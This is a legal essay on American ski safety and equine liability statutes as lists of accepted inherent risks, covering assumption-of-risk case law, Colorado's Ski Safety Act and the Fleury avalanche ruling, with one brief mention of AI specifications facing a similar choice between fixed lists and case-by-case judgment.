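# Ski Safety Acts and Equine Liability Statutes as Lists of Accepted Risks, and the Case for Similar Lists in AI Specifications

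## Accepted risk before the statutes, and why legislatures wrote lists

Ski safety acts and equine liability statutes are American state laws that settle in advance which dangers a skier or rider accepts by taking part. Lawyers call these dangers inherent risks, and most of the statutes list them. A person injured by an inherent risk generally has no claim against the operator, the business or person that runs the ski area or horse activity.

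If a skier hits a rock and breaks a leg, either the skier or the operator has to bear the hospital bills and lost wages. A jury might decide which after hearing the evidence, or a judge might rule that the case should never reach a jury. The operator's lawyers might already have decided it in the small print on the ticket, or a legislature might have done so years earlier by writing "rocks" into a statute. American states have tried all of these, often several at once.

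### Negligence and assumption of risk

Negligence is carelessness that makes a person legally liable for the harm it causes. The injured person, the plaintiff, has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), breached it, and thereby caused the injury. A property owner, for example, ordinarily has to take reasonable care to remove dangerous conditions. Applying this rule literally to a ski mountain would be absurd, because much of the terrain that customers pay to ski is dangerous.

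Judges dealt with the difficulty through the doctrine of assumption of risk, which limits or bars recovery for a danger that the injured person accepted. *Assuming the Risk* (Feldman and Stein, 2010), a study of ski litigation in three states, traces the doctrine to nineteenth-century disputes between employers and workers. In a 1900 case, a worker at an axe factory complained about an unsafe hatchet rack. His superintendent told him, in substance, to use the rack or leave, and a hatchet later fell on him. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, denied him any recovery because he had understood the danger and stayed. The doctrine is much easier to justify for skiing, which is voluntary, than for a worker whose alternative was to lose his job.

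For a long time, assumption of risk existed alongside another complete defence, contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the accident got nothing. From the 1960s, states moved to comparative negligence, which divides the loss by fault, so a defendant who was 75 per cent responsible pays 75 per cent of the damages. Courts could then no longer avoid deciding whether a plaintiff who "assumed the risk" had acted in a way that could be weighed against the defendant's conduct, or whether the defendant had done nothing wrong.

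In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the California Supreme Court answered that the phrase covers both situations and that courts should treat them differently. The case arose from a touch football game at half-time of the 1987 Super Bowl. By her own account, Kendra Knight told Michael Jewett to play less roughly or she would have to stop playing. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand. She lost her little finger after three failed operations.

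Under what the court called primary assumption of risk, the defendant has no duty to protect the plaintiff from the danger in question, so there is no fault to divide and the claim fails completely. Under secondary assumption of risk, the defendant did breach a duty, but the plaintiff knew of the resulting danger and went ahead anyway, so the jury divides the loss between them. The court gave examples from skiing. Moguls, the bumps on a ski run, are part of the sport, and a resort has no duty to flatten them. But a resort must take care to keep its towropes in working order, and a skier injured by a neglected rope can recover damages even if she knew that the resort sometimes neglected its ropes.

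The California Supreme Court affirmed summary judgment for Jewett, so Knight lost without a trial. As the court restated the rule in a later case, a player breaches the duty owed to other players only by intentionally injuring someone or by acting so recklessly that the conduct falls outside the ordinary activity of the sport.

Under *Knight*, whether a skier "accepts the risk" does not depend on what she knew. A total novice who has never heard of a mogul has no claim when she falls over one. Justice Kennard, dissenting, would have kept a test of implied consent, which depends on what the particular plaintiff knew and chose. The lead opinion rejected that test for two main reasons. First, consent to negligence is a fiction, since every driver knows that other drivers may be careless but does not excuse them by choosing to drive. Second, if liability depended on each plaintiff's knowledge,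 two defendants who behaved identically could get opposite results for reasons that neither could have discovered. Almost every case would also need a trial to establish what the plaintiff had expected, whereas a judge can decide early whether a duty exists.

This makes the law more predictable, but "accepted" becomes slightly misleading, because the novice has accepted the mogul only in the sense that the law makes her bear its consequences.

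The answer also depends on the defendant's role. The California Supreme Court discussed a 1938 baseball case in which a flying bat hit a spectator as she walked through the stands. The jury cleared the player who let go of the bat but held the stadium owner liable. The appeal court found the verdicts consistent because the owner had a separate duty to provide a reasonably safe stadium. On this view, an operator need not remove the risks inherent in a sport but must take care not to increase them. Courts have also considered what the operator could do to reduce a risk "without altering the nature of the sport", which leaves much to argue about.

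### Risks accepted by contract and risks accepted by statute

A customer can also accept risk by agreeing to a release, or waiver, in which they give up claims against the operator. Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado Ski Law in the 21st Century* (2023) reports that every Colorado ski area has for years put a release in its day tickets and season passes, and that online buyers must click "yes" to it before paying. The wording is typically as broad as possible, covering the negligence of lift attendants, rental equipment, and injuries in restaurants, toilets and parking lots, none of which has much to do with the dangers of skiing. Few customers read it if they behave like the 2,000 American consumers Deloitte surveyed in 2017, 91 per cent of whom agreed to online terms without reading them.

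A statute that declares a risk accepted binds every skier, including those who signed nothing or never read the ticket. It is also narrower than a release, because it covers only the risks that belong to the sport and not, for example, hazards in the parking lot. Courts may refuse to enforce a release as contrary to public policy. Vermont's highest court did so with a ski area's waiver in 1995, although Feldman and Stein note that a California court upheld a ski school's release the following year. A judge cannot easily throw out a statute on the same ground, because the statute is itself the legislature's statement of public policy.

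### The Flopper, the stump and the bush

The formula that later governed American skiing comes from an amusement park case, *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929). The ride, "the Flopper" at Coney Island, was a belt that ran up a slope between padded walls. Riders sat or stood on it, and the attraction was that many of them fell. James Murphy, a vigorous young man, fell, sued, and won before a jury. The New York Court of Appeals reversed, with one judge dissenting, and ordered a new trial. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a person who takes part in such a sport accepts its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary", and that the timorous may stay at home. He said the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure or unobserved.

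The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont brought the formula to skiing in *Wright et al. v. Mt. Mansfield Lift, Inc., et al* (1951). In January 1949 Florine Wright, an intermediate skier, paid 75 cents to ride the chairlift at Stowe. She was slowing to a stop on smooth snow on an intermediate trail when she fell and broke her left leg. A companion brushed the snow aside and found a tree stump four or five inches high. The judge directed a verdict for the defendants rather than let the jury decide. He reasoned that snow conditions change by the hour, that roots and rocks may lie under a thin cover, and that no operator can warn of every such "mutation of nature". He contrasted the stump with a tractor parked round a bend or a telephone wire that had fallen across the trail, for which a resort might be liable.

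The reasoning is a little strained. The stump was obvious only in that skiers know such things lie under snow, and it was hardly a mutation of nature, because someone had sawn the tree down. The claim that the stump was *necessary* is easier to defend. Innkeepers, state foresters and local residents helped to clear the trails in summer, and the association that patrolled the trails had a budget of about $3,000 for the winter.

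On 10 February 1974, James Sunday, a 20-year-old beginner, was crossing a novice trail at Stratton Mountain at about a fast walking pace when his ski caught in a small bush under loose snow. He fell off the edge of the trail, hit a boulder, and was left quadriplegic. A jury found that the resort's negligence was the sole cause and awarded him $1.5 million, which according to Feldman and Stein was $250,000 more than he had asked for.

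On appeal the resort relied on *Wright*. But the Vermont Supreme Court's opinion in *Sunday v. Stratton Corp* (1978) records that many of the resort's own witnesses had sworn that no bush could have been there. Crews had cleared the trail of stumps and brush, picked out the larger stones by hand, and sown grass to choke other growth. About 52 patrollers were on duty that day, and at least 17 pieces of heavy equipment were available. The resort could hardly argue that such bushes are part of skiing after arguing that its methods made them impossible. The court upheld the verdict and remarked that the timorous no longer need stay at home, because the industry now made a concerted effort to attract them.

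The court still accepted the older principle that a participant takes on the obvious and necessary dangers of a sport, as did Sunday himself. The resort conceded in its brief that the stump in *Wright* might count as negligence by the 1970s, given improvements in grooming. The two cases, 27 years apart, applied the same test to things hidden under snow and reached opposite results, largely because machinery had changed which dangers were necessary. The next year, in *Green v. Sherburne Corp* (1979), the Vermont Supreme Court repeated that operators have no duty to warn of dangers inherent in skiing. The plaintiff, a nine-year-old who had skied into an unpadded utility pole, lost.

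### How the insurers and the industry reacted

Operators and insurers thought *Sunday* mattered beyond the one well-kept trail it concerned. The 1977 trial verdict alarmed the only two major insurers that covered ski areas, a subsidiary of the American International Group and Lloyd's of London. Feldman and Stein report that premiums rose across the country, in some places threefold. The head of Bristol Mountain in New York said that eleven cents of every ticket dollar went to liability insurance, up from about two cents a couple of years earlier. Four small Vermont ski areas closed, including Little Underhill Ski Bowl, which shut in mid-season after its premium tripled.

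The verdict may not have fully justified the alarm. The size of the award irritated the insurers, as did a physician's later claim that Sunday had been drunk and had admitted he never encountered a bush. But the belief that Vermont had abandoned the old rule was mistaken, as later courts pointed out. Feldman and Stein also suggest in a footnote that insurers may overstate liability risks to justify higher rates. The closures were real, but the evidence linking them to insurance is mostly what the owners said at the time.

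On 30 June 1977, within weeks of the trial court's decision, the National Ski Areas Association, the operators' trade body, circulated a model Ski Area Safety and Liability Act for its state affiliates to take to their legislatures. Vermont passed the first ski safety statute just before its Supreme Court ruled on the appeal. By 1990, twenty-four states had such statutes.

The reasons legislators gave closely match the insurance story. In *Utah Code § 78B-4-401*, the Utah Legislature found that skiing contributed significantly to the state's economy, that few insurers were willing to cover ski operators, and that premiums had risen sharply "due to confusion as to whether a skier assumes the risks". Its stated purpose was to clarify the law, establish that certain risks are inherent in skiing, and bar recovery for injuries that result from them. *Sunday* did not bind Utah courts, but by the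 legislators' account, uncertainty was enough to raise the price of insurance, and a list was a way to reduce that uncertainty. Their list includes changing weather, snow and ice, surface and subsurface conditions, collisions with lift towers and other skiers, and skiers' failure to ski within their ability.

Plaintiffs' lawyers called such acts special-interest immunity legislation. The industry replied that the acts only codified a division of responsibility that judges had always recognised. Both were partly right, since the operators' trade body supplied the draft and much of its content came from older cases.

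It is much less clear whether the statutes gave the industry what it wanted. California has a large ski industry and no ski safety statute, yet Feldman and Stein found that operators fared better in court there than in Vermont or Colorado, which both have one. They concede that their data are imperfect, and resorts in the three states may have faced different cases. Still, the finding weakens the claim that an operator needs a statute to win.

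Many states passed acts similar to the ski statutes for horse riding, and some did so for roller-skating rinks and baseball spectators. animallaw.info's *Equine Liability* also summarizes statutes covering oxen in Virginia, farm animals and livestock shows in Texas, and cattle in Tennessee, where owners must post signs warning visitors that the owners are not liable for the inherent risks of "bovine activities".

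### Rules and standards

When legislatures began to write lists, they moved from what legal theorists call *standards* toward what they call *rules*. A standard, such as an instruction to drive with reasonable care, gets its content when somebody applies it. The author of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes its content in advance. Cardozo's "obvious and necessary" is a standard, while Utah's entry for collisions with lift towers is much closer to a rule.

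An insurer can price a rule more easily than a standard, and a judge can apply it without a long trial. But a rule can become outdated, as the Vermont cases show. If the legislature had written "snow-covered stumps" into a statute in 1951, the result in *Wright* would have stayed fixed while grooming machines improved, until somebody remembered to amend the statute. Under the standard, the law changed without an amendment, but through a verdict that surprised the whole industry.

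The contrast between a standard and a list is not absolute, because a standard becomes more specific as courts decide more cases. California's judges, without a statute to work from, have built something like a list through their decisions. One opinion, reproduced in part on Recreation Law, a website on outdoor-recreation cases, includes moguls, trees beside the run and snow-covered stumps among the risks for which a skier cannot recover damages. A list can also become more like a standard when a legislature words it so broadly that a court has to decide what it means.

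An AI specification is a document in which an AI company sets out how its model should behave. The company faces the same choice about requests from adults for help with something dangerous mainly to themselves. It can list in advance the risks a person may take on, or let the model judge each request.

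## What the Colorado ski statute says, clause by clause

Colorado's Ski Safety Act of 1979 fills about ten pages of the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024* (2024), and a good part of it is about signs. In 1990 the legislature added the sentence that matters most to an injured skier, an immunity clause that bars claims against the operator. It also added a definition of the dangers the clause covers, a compulsory warning on lift tickets, and limits on damages.

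The 1979 version set out the duties of operators and skiers and made breaching them negligence, but it left people unsure whether skiers accepted the dangers that remained. As the Colorado Supreme Court recounted in *Stamp v. Vail Corp* (2007), legislators in 1990 complained that operators still faced lawsuits, and attributed part of the cost to "confusion" on this point. Utah's legislators gave much the same reason for their act.

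### The immunity clause

The immunity clause, section 33-44-112, bars a skier from suing a ski area operator, or recovering anything from one, for an injury that results from an inherent danger or risk of skiing.

"Skier" here includes snowboarders, people on sleds and tubes, and even someone who came only to use the ski area's facilities. The Colorado courts read "injury" to include death. The clause also overrides any contrary judicial decision or statute, including the state's general rules on comparative negligence and assumption of risk. If the danger is inherent, the claim fails completely, as it does under California's doctrine of primary assumption of risk.

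The clause applies regardless of what the skier knew, signed or chose. Another section provides that each skier "expressly accepts and assumes the risk" of the inherent dangers, even though the skier doesn't have to express anything.

### Seven categories of danger

Section 33-44-103(3.5) defines inherent dangers and risks. It opens with a general phrase, "those dangers or conditions that are part of the sport of skiing", followed by the word "including", which judges have disagreed over, and a long list. Justice Márquez counted seven categories in the list when dissenting in *Fleury v. IntraWest Winter Park Operations Corp* (2016), a Colorado Supreme Court case about an avalanche.

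| Category | What the legislature added to it |
|---|---|
| Changing weather conditions | Nothing |
| Snow conditions "as they exist or may change" | Ten examples, among them powder, slush, crust, ice and machine-made snow |
| Surface or subsurface conditions | Examples such as rocks, stumps, trees, bare spots, cliffs and extreme terrain |
| Impact with objects | Lift towers, signs, fences, hydrants and pipes, "or other man-made structures" |
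| Variations in steepness or terrain | "Including but not limited to" roads, jumps, catwalks and freestyle terrain |
| Collisions with other skiers | Nothing |
| Skiers' failure to ski within their own abilities | Nothing |

Márquez put collisions with trees and rocks in the fourth category, but the statute's punctuation puts them in the third. An operator has the same immunity either way.

The legislature used three drafting devices. One is to name a risk without giving examples, as the statute does for weather, collisions with other skiers and skiing beyond one's ability. This works well enough for collisions, which are easy to recognise, but less well for "changing weather conditions", which could apply on almost any afternoon in the mountains.

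The statute gives examples for snow, surface conditions and impacts. "Surface or subsurface conditions" would be too vague by itself, but a judge can tell what sort of thing it means from the examples, which include rocks, stumps and bare spots. Examples can also settle old disputes by naming the hazard involved. Colorado's list includes stumps, like the one that broke Florine Wright's leg in Vermont, and "forest growth", which would presumably cover the bush that caught James Sunday's ski.

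The third device, the phrase "including but not limited to", appears only before the examples in the category for steepness and terrain. It lets a court add to those examples without straining the text. The category also covers terrain "whether natural or as a result of slope design, snowmaking or grooming operations", so the skier accepts some features that the operator built on purpose.

The last category, failure to ski within one's ability, is an odd entry in a list of dangers because, unlike ice or trees, it is a fault in the injured person. Under comparative negligence, that fault might only reduce the damages, but under the statute it can defeat the claim altogether.

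### Extreme terrain, by the numbers

The statute lists "extreme terrain", a term the legislature added in 2004, as an example under surface conditions. It separately defines the term as a place inside the ski area boundary that contains cliffs rising at least 20 feet over a 15-foot run, "and" slopes with an average pitch of at least 50 degrees over a 100-foot run. If "run" means horizontal distance, the minimum cliff has an angle of about 53 degrees and the minimum slope drops about 119 feet, so the two are about equally steep and the main difference is that the slope is longer.

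This part of the definition comes closest to a fixed numerical limit, but it is still ambiguous. Read literally, "and" means a place must have both the cliff and the slope, though the legislature may well have meant that either is enough.

The numbers also matter less to the skier's acceptance of risk than to which sign the operator must put up. A 49-degree slope is not extreme terrain, but if someone falls on one, the operator can still rely on the category for variations in steepness. The operator must mark the usual way into extreme terrain with two black diamonds, one containing an E and the other an X.

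### Two exclusions

The statute then limits the list in two sentences. The first excludes from the inherent dangers "the negligence of a ski area operator" as described in section 33-44-104(2), which is much narrower than carelessness in general. That section treats a breach of the Act's requirements, or of the rules of the state board that regulates lifts, as negligence to the extent that it causes an injury. This is negligence per se, in which breaking the rule is itself the carelessness, so nobody has to debate what a reasonable operator would have done.

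A skier who hits a snowmaking hydrant ordinarily has no claim, because impact with a hydrant is on the list. But the operator has to mark and pad any hydrant that is not readily visible from 100 feet. If the hydrant needed padding and had none, she can sue for the harm the missing padding caused, though not for a broken wrist she would have suffered anyway. On the face of the text, this exclusion does not cover a listed danger if the operator was careless but breached no requirement of the Act or the board.

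The other sentence preserves the operator's liability for injuries caused by "the use or operation of ski lifts". Skiing into a lift tower is therefore an inherent danger, but if a chair drops from the cable beside that tower, the passenger's claim is outside the immunity. The distinction makes sense because a skier chooses her route down the hill, while a passenger on a chairlift has little control over the ride.

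### What skiers must do, and what they have supposedly read

The Act also imposes duties on skiers, most in section 33-44-109. Skiers must control their speed and course and keep a proper lookout. The person coming downhill has the primary duty to avoid anyone below, while a person who starts from a standstill or joins a trail from the side must avoid those already moving. Skiers must also stay off closed trails, keep clear of vehicles and lift towers, use a strap or brake to stop a runaway ski, and not ski while impaired by alcohol or drugs. Anyone involved in a collision that injures somebody must give their name and address to the ski patrol or another employee, although they may go for help first.

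Some of these duties carry penalties. Skiing a closed trail, skiing while impaired, or knowingly crossing from the ski area onto closed neighbouring land is a civil infraction with a fine of up to $1,000. Leaving a collision without giving a name is a petty offence. Civil liability is probably more important than these penalties. A skier or operator who breaches the Act is negligent to the extent that the breach injures someone.

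Each skier also "solely has the responsibility for knowing the range of his own ability", which is hard on beginners, who have had little chance to find out. Trail signs give them some help by marking the easiest trails with a green circle, more difficult ones with a blue square and the most difficult with a black diamond. But the grades only compare trails within one ski area, so a green trail on a steep mountain may be harder than a blue trail on a gentler one.

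The Act requires skiers to heed the signs, and it also requires courts to presume that each skier has "seen and understood" all the information posted under the Act near the base lifts, on the lift, and on the trails he is skiing. If the operator can show that the required lift signs were present, visible and readable when the lift opened that day, a court also presumes that every passenger saw and understood them. Contrary evidence can normally overcome a legal presumption, but these provisions do not specify what evidence would be enough.

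Operators need only keep signs readable in "conditions of ordinary visibility", which the Act defines as daylight and, where applicable, night-time without rain or snow. When visibility drops, the skier must find the signs and work out what they mean, so a resort does not have to prove what each skier read in a snowstorm. "Understood" therefore describes a legal assumption about skiers, who may not have read the signs.

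The legislature wrote the most important notice word for word. Operators must print it on every lift ticket and post it where they sell tickets and ski lessons and where skiers can see it on their way to each base lift. The signs must be white and at least three feet square, with "WARNING" in red and the rest in black letters at least an inch high. According to the notice, skiers under Colorado law assume the risk of injury from the inherent dangers of skiing and may not recover from the operator for those injuries. The notice includes a shortened list of these dangers: weather, snow, bare spots, rocks, stumps, trees, collisions, variations in terrain and the failure to ski within one's ability.

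The ticket notice omits cliffs, streambeds, jumps and extreme terrain, all of which are in the definition. More seriously, the legislature left both exclusions out of the notice. A skier who read every word would learn that she cannot sue over a collision with a man-made object, but not that she may be able to if the resort failed to mark or pad it. The immunity clause applies even if nobody read the notice or the notice is missing. A resort that left it off the ticket would breach the Act, but an injured skier would still have to show that the omission caused her injury.

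### The limits on damages

If a skier's claim survives all this, section 33-44-113 still limits the amount the skier can recover, with smaller caps inside a larger one. Márquez referred in *Fleury* to the larger cap of one million dollars, while the main dispute in *Stamp* concerned a smaller cap of $250,000. Counsel Stack's *Colorado § 33-44-113* (2026), a current copy of the section, has the same figures and records no amendment since 1990.

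A skier can recover at most $1 million from an operator at present value, meaning what future payments are worth as a lump sum today. Within that total, the statute sets separate $250,000 caps on noneconomic loss, such as pain and suffering, and on derivative claims, which other people bring because of the skier's injury. A spouse's claim for lost companionship is the usual example of a derivative claim.

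A judge may exceed the $1 million cap for good cause if applying it would be unfair, but only to cover future earnings or future medical and other health-care costs. Suppose a skier has $200,000 in past medical bills, $900,000 in future care, $400,000 in lost future earnings, and $600,000 in pain and suffering. The statute limits the pain and suffering award to $250,000, which brings the total to $1.75 million. The cap reduces this to $1 million, and the judge may then restore up to $750,000, because future care and earnings account for at least that much. Nobody may tell the jury about the limits, and they do not apply to someone injured while riding a lift. A skier has only two years to sue, regardless of the amount at stake.

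*Stamp* shows how severe the smaller cap can be. Ashley Stamp, a thirteen-year-old ski racer, died on a warm-up run at Vail when she and a resort employee driving a snowmobile came over a blind knoll from opposite sides and collided. Her parents argued that the cap did not cover deaths, and that the state's Wrongful Death Act allowed unlimited compensation if the death was a "felonious killing". The Colorado Supreme Court held that the Ski Safety Act controlled and that they could recover no more than $250,000 in compensation. But it let them add a claim for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, because they had enough evidence of wilful and wanton conduct for a jury to decide the question.

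### Two accidents

Suppose a woman skiing a blue trail slips on ice, slides into a tree and breaks her pelvis. She sues the resort. The statute lists ice as an example of a snow condition and trees as an example of a surface condition, and it also lists collisions with natural objects. Any one of these would be enough to make her injury the result of an inherent danger. Because no lift was involved, she has to show that the resort violated the Act or the lift board's rules. She might have a case if the resort had failed to put the required difficulty sign at the top of the trail and she could show that she would have turned back on seeing it. Otherwise she has no case, even if it was her first day on skis and she didn't know that snow could be so hard.

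Suppose instead that she stays upright and a man skiing too fast from above runs into her. Her claim against the resort is no stronger, because "collisions with other skiers" is one of the seven categories. She also cannot easily argue that the resort should have removed the man from the mountain earlier. The Act allows an operator to revoke a reckless skier's privileges, but states that this power creates no duty to protect other people from him.

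She has a good claim against the man himself. The Act provides that the risk of a collision between skiers "is neither an inherent risk nor a risk assumed by a skier" when one skier sues another. He was the one coming downhill, so he had the primary duty to avoid her, and his breach of it is negligence. The caps do not protect him, because they limit only what a skier recovers from an operator. If she had pulled out from the side of the trail without looking, she would have breached a duty of her own, and her share of the fault could reduce her damages.

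The same collision is therefore an inherent risk in one lawsuit and not in the other. These results are consistent because whether a risk counts as "inherent" depends on the defendant as well as on the nature of skiing. A skier accepts a particular risk *in relation to a particular defendant*. The woman has accepted the danger of fast skiers so far as the resort is concerned, but she has not given up her claim against a skier who hits her.

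California's judges adopted a different rule in *Knight v. Jewett*, the touch football case, under which a player who is merely careless owes the injured player nothing. Colorado's legislature was worried about ski operators' costs, and it gave operators an immunity that it withheld from other skiers. Being able to sue the man who hit her may not help the woman with the broken pelvis much. The resort probably has insurance, but he may have neither insurance nor savings, in which case she will bear most of the loss herself.

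## Risks the list does not name

A skier who hits a tree in Colorado has little basis for a claim against the ski area operator, because the legislature listed trees as an accepted risk. Judges have had more trouble with dangers that the statutes do not name, such as an avalanche or a hut for timing equipment at the end of a race course. To determine whether the operator is immune, a judge must decide whether the list is complete and how broadly to read its terms. In the main cases, how broadly the judges read the terms has mattered more.

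### Closed lists, open lists and four canons

A *closed list* covers only the risks it names. If a statute provided that the inherent risks of skiing "are ice, rocks and trees", a skier who fell into a streambed could still bring a claim, because the list omits streambeds. An *open list* gives examples, so it may also cover unnamed risks of the same kind. Legislatures usually make a list open by adding words such as "including but not limited to". Michigan's ski list and Texas's horse-riding list are both open.

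Colorado's list is harder to classify because it is introduced by the word "including" alone. Lawyers ordinarily take that word to introduce examples. But if a legislature writes "including but not limited to" elsewhere in the same statute, it may have left out the extra words because it meant the list to be complete.

Courts deal with such doubts through canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. Four of them matter here.

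- *Expressio unius*: naming some things excludes others. A list that names lift towers and hydrants leaves out parked cars.
- *Noscitur a sociis*: a word is known by its company. Beside "ice" and "crust", "powder" means a kind of snow and not an explosive.
- *Ejusdem generis*: general words follow the kind of the specific ones. After "lift towers, signs, posts, fences", the phrase "other man-made structures" covers a snow gun on a stand but perhaps not the resort's hotel.
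- Strict construction: judges read a statute narrowly when it takes away a right that people had at common law. If it is doubtful whether "other skiers" includes an instructor on foot, the injured skier gets the benefit of the doubt.

Judges have no canon for deciding how much weight to give the others. *Expressio unius* is little use when the legislature has said that the list is not exhaustive, and strict construction is hard to reconcile with a statute whose whole purpose is to take claims away. Judges who accept all four canons can still reach different results, as they did in Colorado.

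### The avalanche at Winter Park

The courts decided *Fleury v. IntraWest* without a trial, so the Colorado Supreme Court had to treat the allegations in the complaint as true.

In January 2012 the Colorado Avalanche Information Center forecast heavy snowstorms and issued an avalanche warning through 23 January. It told skiers to be careful near or below any slope steeper than 30 degrees, because the weak snowpack could not bear even a modest new load. At Winter Park Resort, the old snow on a run called Trestle Trees had become unstable before the storms. Winter Park knew about the warnings and the unstable snow, and that Trestle Trees was among the places most likely to slide, but it left the run open and put up no avalanche signs. On 22 January an avalanche on Trestle Trees killed Christopher Norris.

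His widow, Salynda Fleury, sued for negligence and wrongful death. The trial judge dismissed the claim, finding that the avalanche resulted from a combination of three things on the statutory list: changing weather, snow conditions, and variations in steepness or terrain. The judge thought the legislature did not need to write "avalanches" because the word "including" introduced only examples.

On appeal, Fleury argued that the definition was a finite list and that adding avalanches would enlarge the operator's immunity, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Wrongful Death Claims Under the Ski Safety Act*. The Court of Appeals disagreed. It read "include" as extending the definition beyond the listed items, and it also relied on the combination of weather, snow and terrain. Judge Jones dissented, accusing his colleagues of cobbling together three categories and pointing out that people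 and other causes can also set off an avalanche.

The Colorado Supreme Court affirmed in 2016, with two justices dissenting, but it used only one item from the list, "snow conditions as they exist or may change". Justice Eid, writing for the majority, started from the dictionary definition of a condition as a state of being, and reasoned that a snow condition describes the snow at a given time. Under the statute, snow conditions may change, and one obvious way they change is that wind or gravity moves the snow. An avalanche is essentially snow that gravity has moved. On Trestle Trees, fresh snow on an unstable base had become, within moments, a mound at the bottom of the slope. The majority concluded that Norris had died from changing snow conditions, so the immunity clause barred his widow's claim.

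In two footnotes, the majority set aside larger questions. It did not decide whether "including" makes Colorado's list closed or open, which was reasonable because a risk that fits a named item is covered either way. It also declined to consider whether it had to read the immunity strictly, which is harder to defend. Strict construction is a rule about how to read phrases like "snow conditions". A court can skip it only if the phrase has one plain meaning, and three of the appellate judges in the case thought the majority had the meaning wrong.

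### The dissent

Justice Márquez, joined by Justice Gabriel, accepted the majority's definition of a snow condition as the physical state of the snow, but concluded that an avalanche is not a condition because it is an event. She relied on *noscitur a sociis*, the principle that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. The statute's examples include powder, crust, slush and ice, all of which describe what the snow is like. On her reading, a condition changes when powder becomes packed powder or ice softens into slush, and whether the snow is on a precipice or in a heap at the bottom is a separate matter.

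Márquez also took up the question the majority had avoided, and concluded that the word "including" limits Colorado's list to what follows it. The 1990 bill that added the definition originally introduced the list with "including, but not limited to", and legislators struck out the last four words. Representative McInnis, a sponsor, told a House committee that the change was "a slight narrowing", and that the items that follow "are the inherent risks and dangers that are being referred ...". The legislature kept the longer phrase elsewhere in the same definition, before the examples of terrain.

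She also argued that skiers can largely control the listed hazards, or perceive and generally avoid them, whereas an average skier lacks the training and resources to judge whether a slope will avalanche. The ski area has both. She rejected the idea that only experts need worry, because Trestle Trees was an open, designated run, and many expert slopes join beginners' trails or have easy tracks across them. After the ruling, a family of novices crossing the mountain would in theory have to look uphill and estimate the steepness, the new snow and everything else that professional forecasters consider.

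The warning that operators must print on every lift ticket includes "existing and changing snow conditions" but not avalanches. Márquez doubted that anyone reading it would think of avalanches.

She thought the ruling had serious consequences. The Act does not require operators to control avalanches or warn of them, and the ruling removed any common-law duty to do so. The immunity would arguably cover even a slide that the operator had carelessly triggered. As an example of staff triggering a slide, she described a ski patroller at Loveland who threw an explosive charge from a chairlift in 1996 and started an avalanche that destroyed his own car in the parking lot. She accepted that ski areas work hard to reduce the danger and have commercial reasons to do so. On her reading, Fleury would still have had to prove that Winter Park was negligent.

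### Testing both readings

The majority's reading would also cover a slab of snow that slides off a lodge roof and injures a woman taking off her skis, because gravity has moved the snow and so changed its condition in the majority's sense. A judge would probably want to reject that result, and could do so because the definition opens by limiting inherent dangers to those "that are part of the sport of skiing". But the same limit applies to avalanches on open runs, and the majority in *Fleury* never argued that they are part of the sport.

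The dissent's distinction between a condition and an event also has problems. Slipping on ice is an event too, and the statute plainly covers it because the fall results from the ice. A resort could similarly argue that the unstable snowpack, as it existed that morning, was a snow condition and that the avalanche was how it caused harm. The Court of Appeals came close to this argument when it wrote that avalanches result from certain conditions of snow. This argument is better than the majority's because it doesn't require calling a moving avalanche a "condition".

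Márquez could reply that skiers can see or feel all the listed snow conditions but not a buried weak layer, though she overstated how far skiers can perceive or control the listed dangers. The list includes "subsurface conditions," and a skier can do very little about being hit from behind. An avalanche differs from these dangers in degree. Every skier knows that snow may hide a stump and can slow down, but slowing down does little against an avalanche. The useful precaution is to stay off the slope, and the resort is much better placed to know when that is necessary.

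The 1990 history is good evidence of what "including" means, though it comes from one sponsor in one committee. It undermines the trial judge's approach, which depended on the list being open, but not the Supreme Court majority's reasoning, because even a closed list covers an avalanche if an avalanche is a snow condition.

The dissent's reading seems closer to what people mean by "snow conditions", but neither reading is absurd. Legislators added the definition to end confusion, and it has done that poorly.

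### Idaho and Montana name the avalanche

Márquez pointed to Idaho, whose legislature had expressly listed avalanches. In Idaho Statutes' *6-1106. Duties of skiers*, a skier assumes the risk of "any movement of snow including, but not limited to, slides, sloughs or avalanches". "Surface or subsurface snow or ice conditions" is a separate entry, which suggests that Idaho's legislators did not think "conditions" covered movement.

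This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the avalanche entry was new. The earlier text, Idaho Statutes' *Section 6-1106* (2013), listed "snow or ice conditions" but not avalanches. Insurance Journal's *Idaho House Backs New Legal Shield For Ski Areas* (2014) reported that the House voted 61–8 for the change in February 2014. Two Boise lawyers in the House, a Republican and a Democrat, objected that it went too far in protecting negligent operators. Legislators may have added avalanches because the old text did not cover them, or to remove doubt before somebody sued. Either way, they were writing 24 years after Colorado's legislators chose their wording.

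Montana's statute is a better comparison. The text in force from 2007 to 2015, in Montana Code Annotated's *23-2-702. Definitions* (2009), lists "snow conditions as they exist or as they may change", almost exactly Colorado's phrase. The next item is "avalanches, except on open, designated ski trails". The two items make sense together only if "snow conditions" does not include avalanches. Otherwise the exception would have no effect, because skiers would already have accepted the risk of avalanches on those trails under the first item.

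The exception was also older than Colorado's definition, having appeared in the same words in an earlier section of the Montana Code Annotated, last amended in 1989. Colorado's legislators may never have looked at Montana's statute when they wrote their own list the following year, but at least one western legislature had already named the danger.

In 2015 the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 164* replaced "designated" with "machine-groomed" in the exception, so the operator now keeps the risk of avalanches only on open, machine-groomed trails. An avalanche like the one on Trestle Trees, an open and designated run, would have fallen outside the inherent risks under Montana's old wording, but a skier would now accept that risk, assuming that nobody grooms a run through trees.

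A legislature can also leave avalanches off the list of accepted risks and regulate them separately. As Márquez noted, Alaska requires each ski area to prepare and carry out a plan that covers avalanche control and rescue, and treats a violation as negligence.

### The tree well at Whitefish

The same Montana bill dealt with tree wells, the pockets of loose snow, branches and air that form around the bases of fir trees. A skier who falls into one head first can suffocate. In a field test that the resort's own expert described, only three of ten people got out without help.

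Niclas Waschle, a sixteen-year-old German exchange student, fell into a tree well at Whitefish Mountain Resort on 29 December 2010 and died four days later. His family sued. *Bill names tree wells as inherent risk of skiing* (Baldwin, 2015) reported that the legislature had passed the bill while the suit awaited trial. The bill extends the listed snow conditions to "any depth or accumulation around or near trees or snowmaking equipment".

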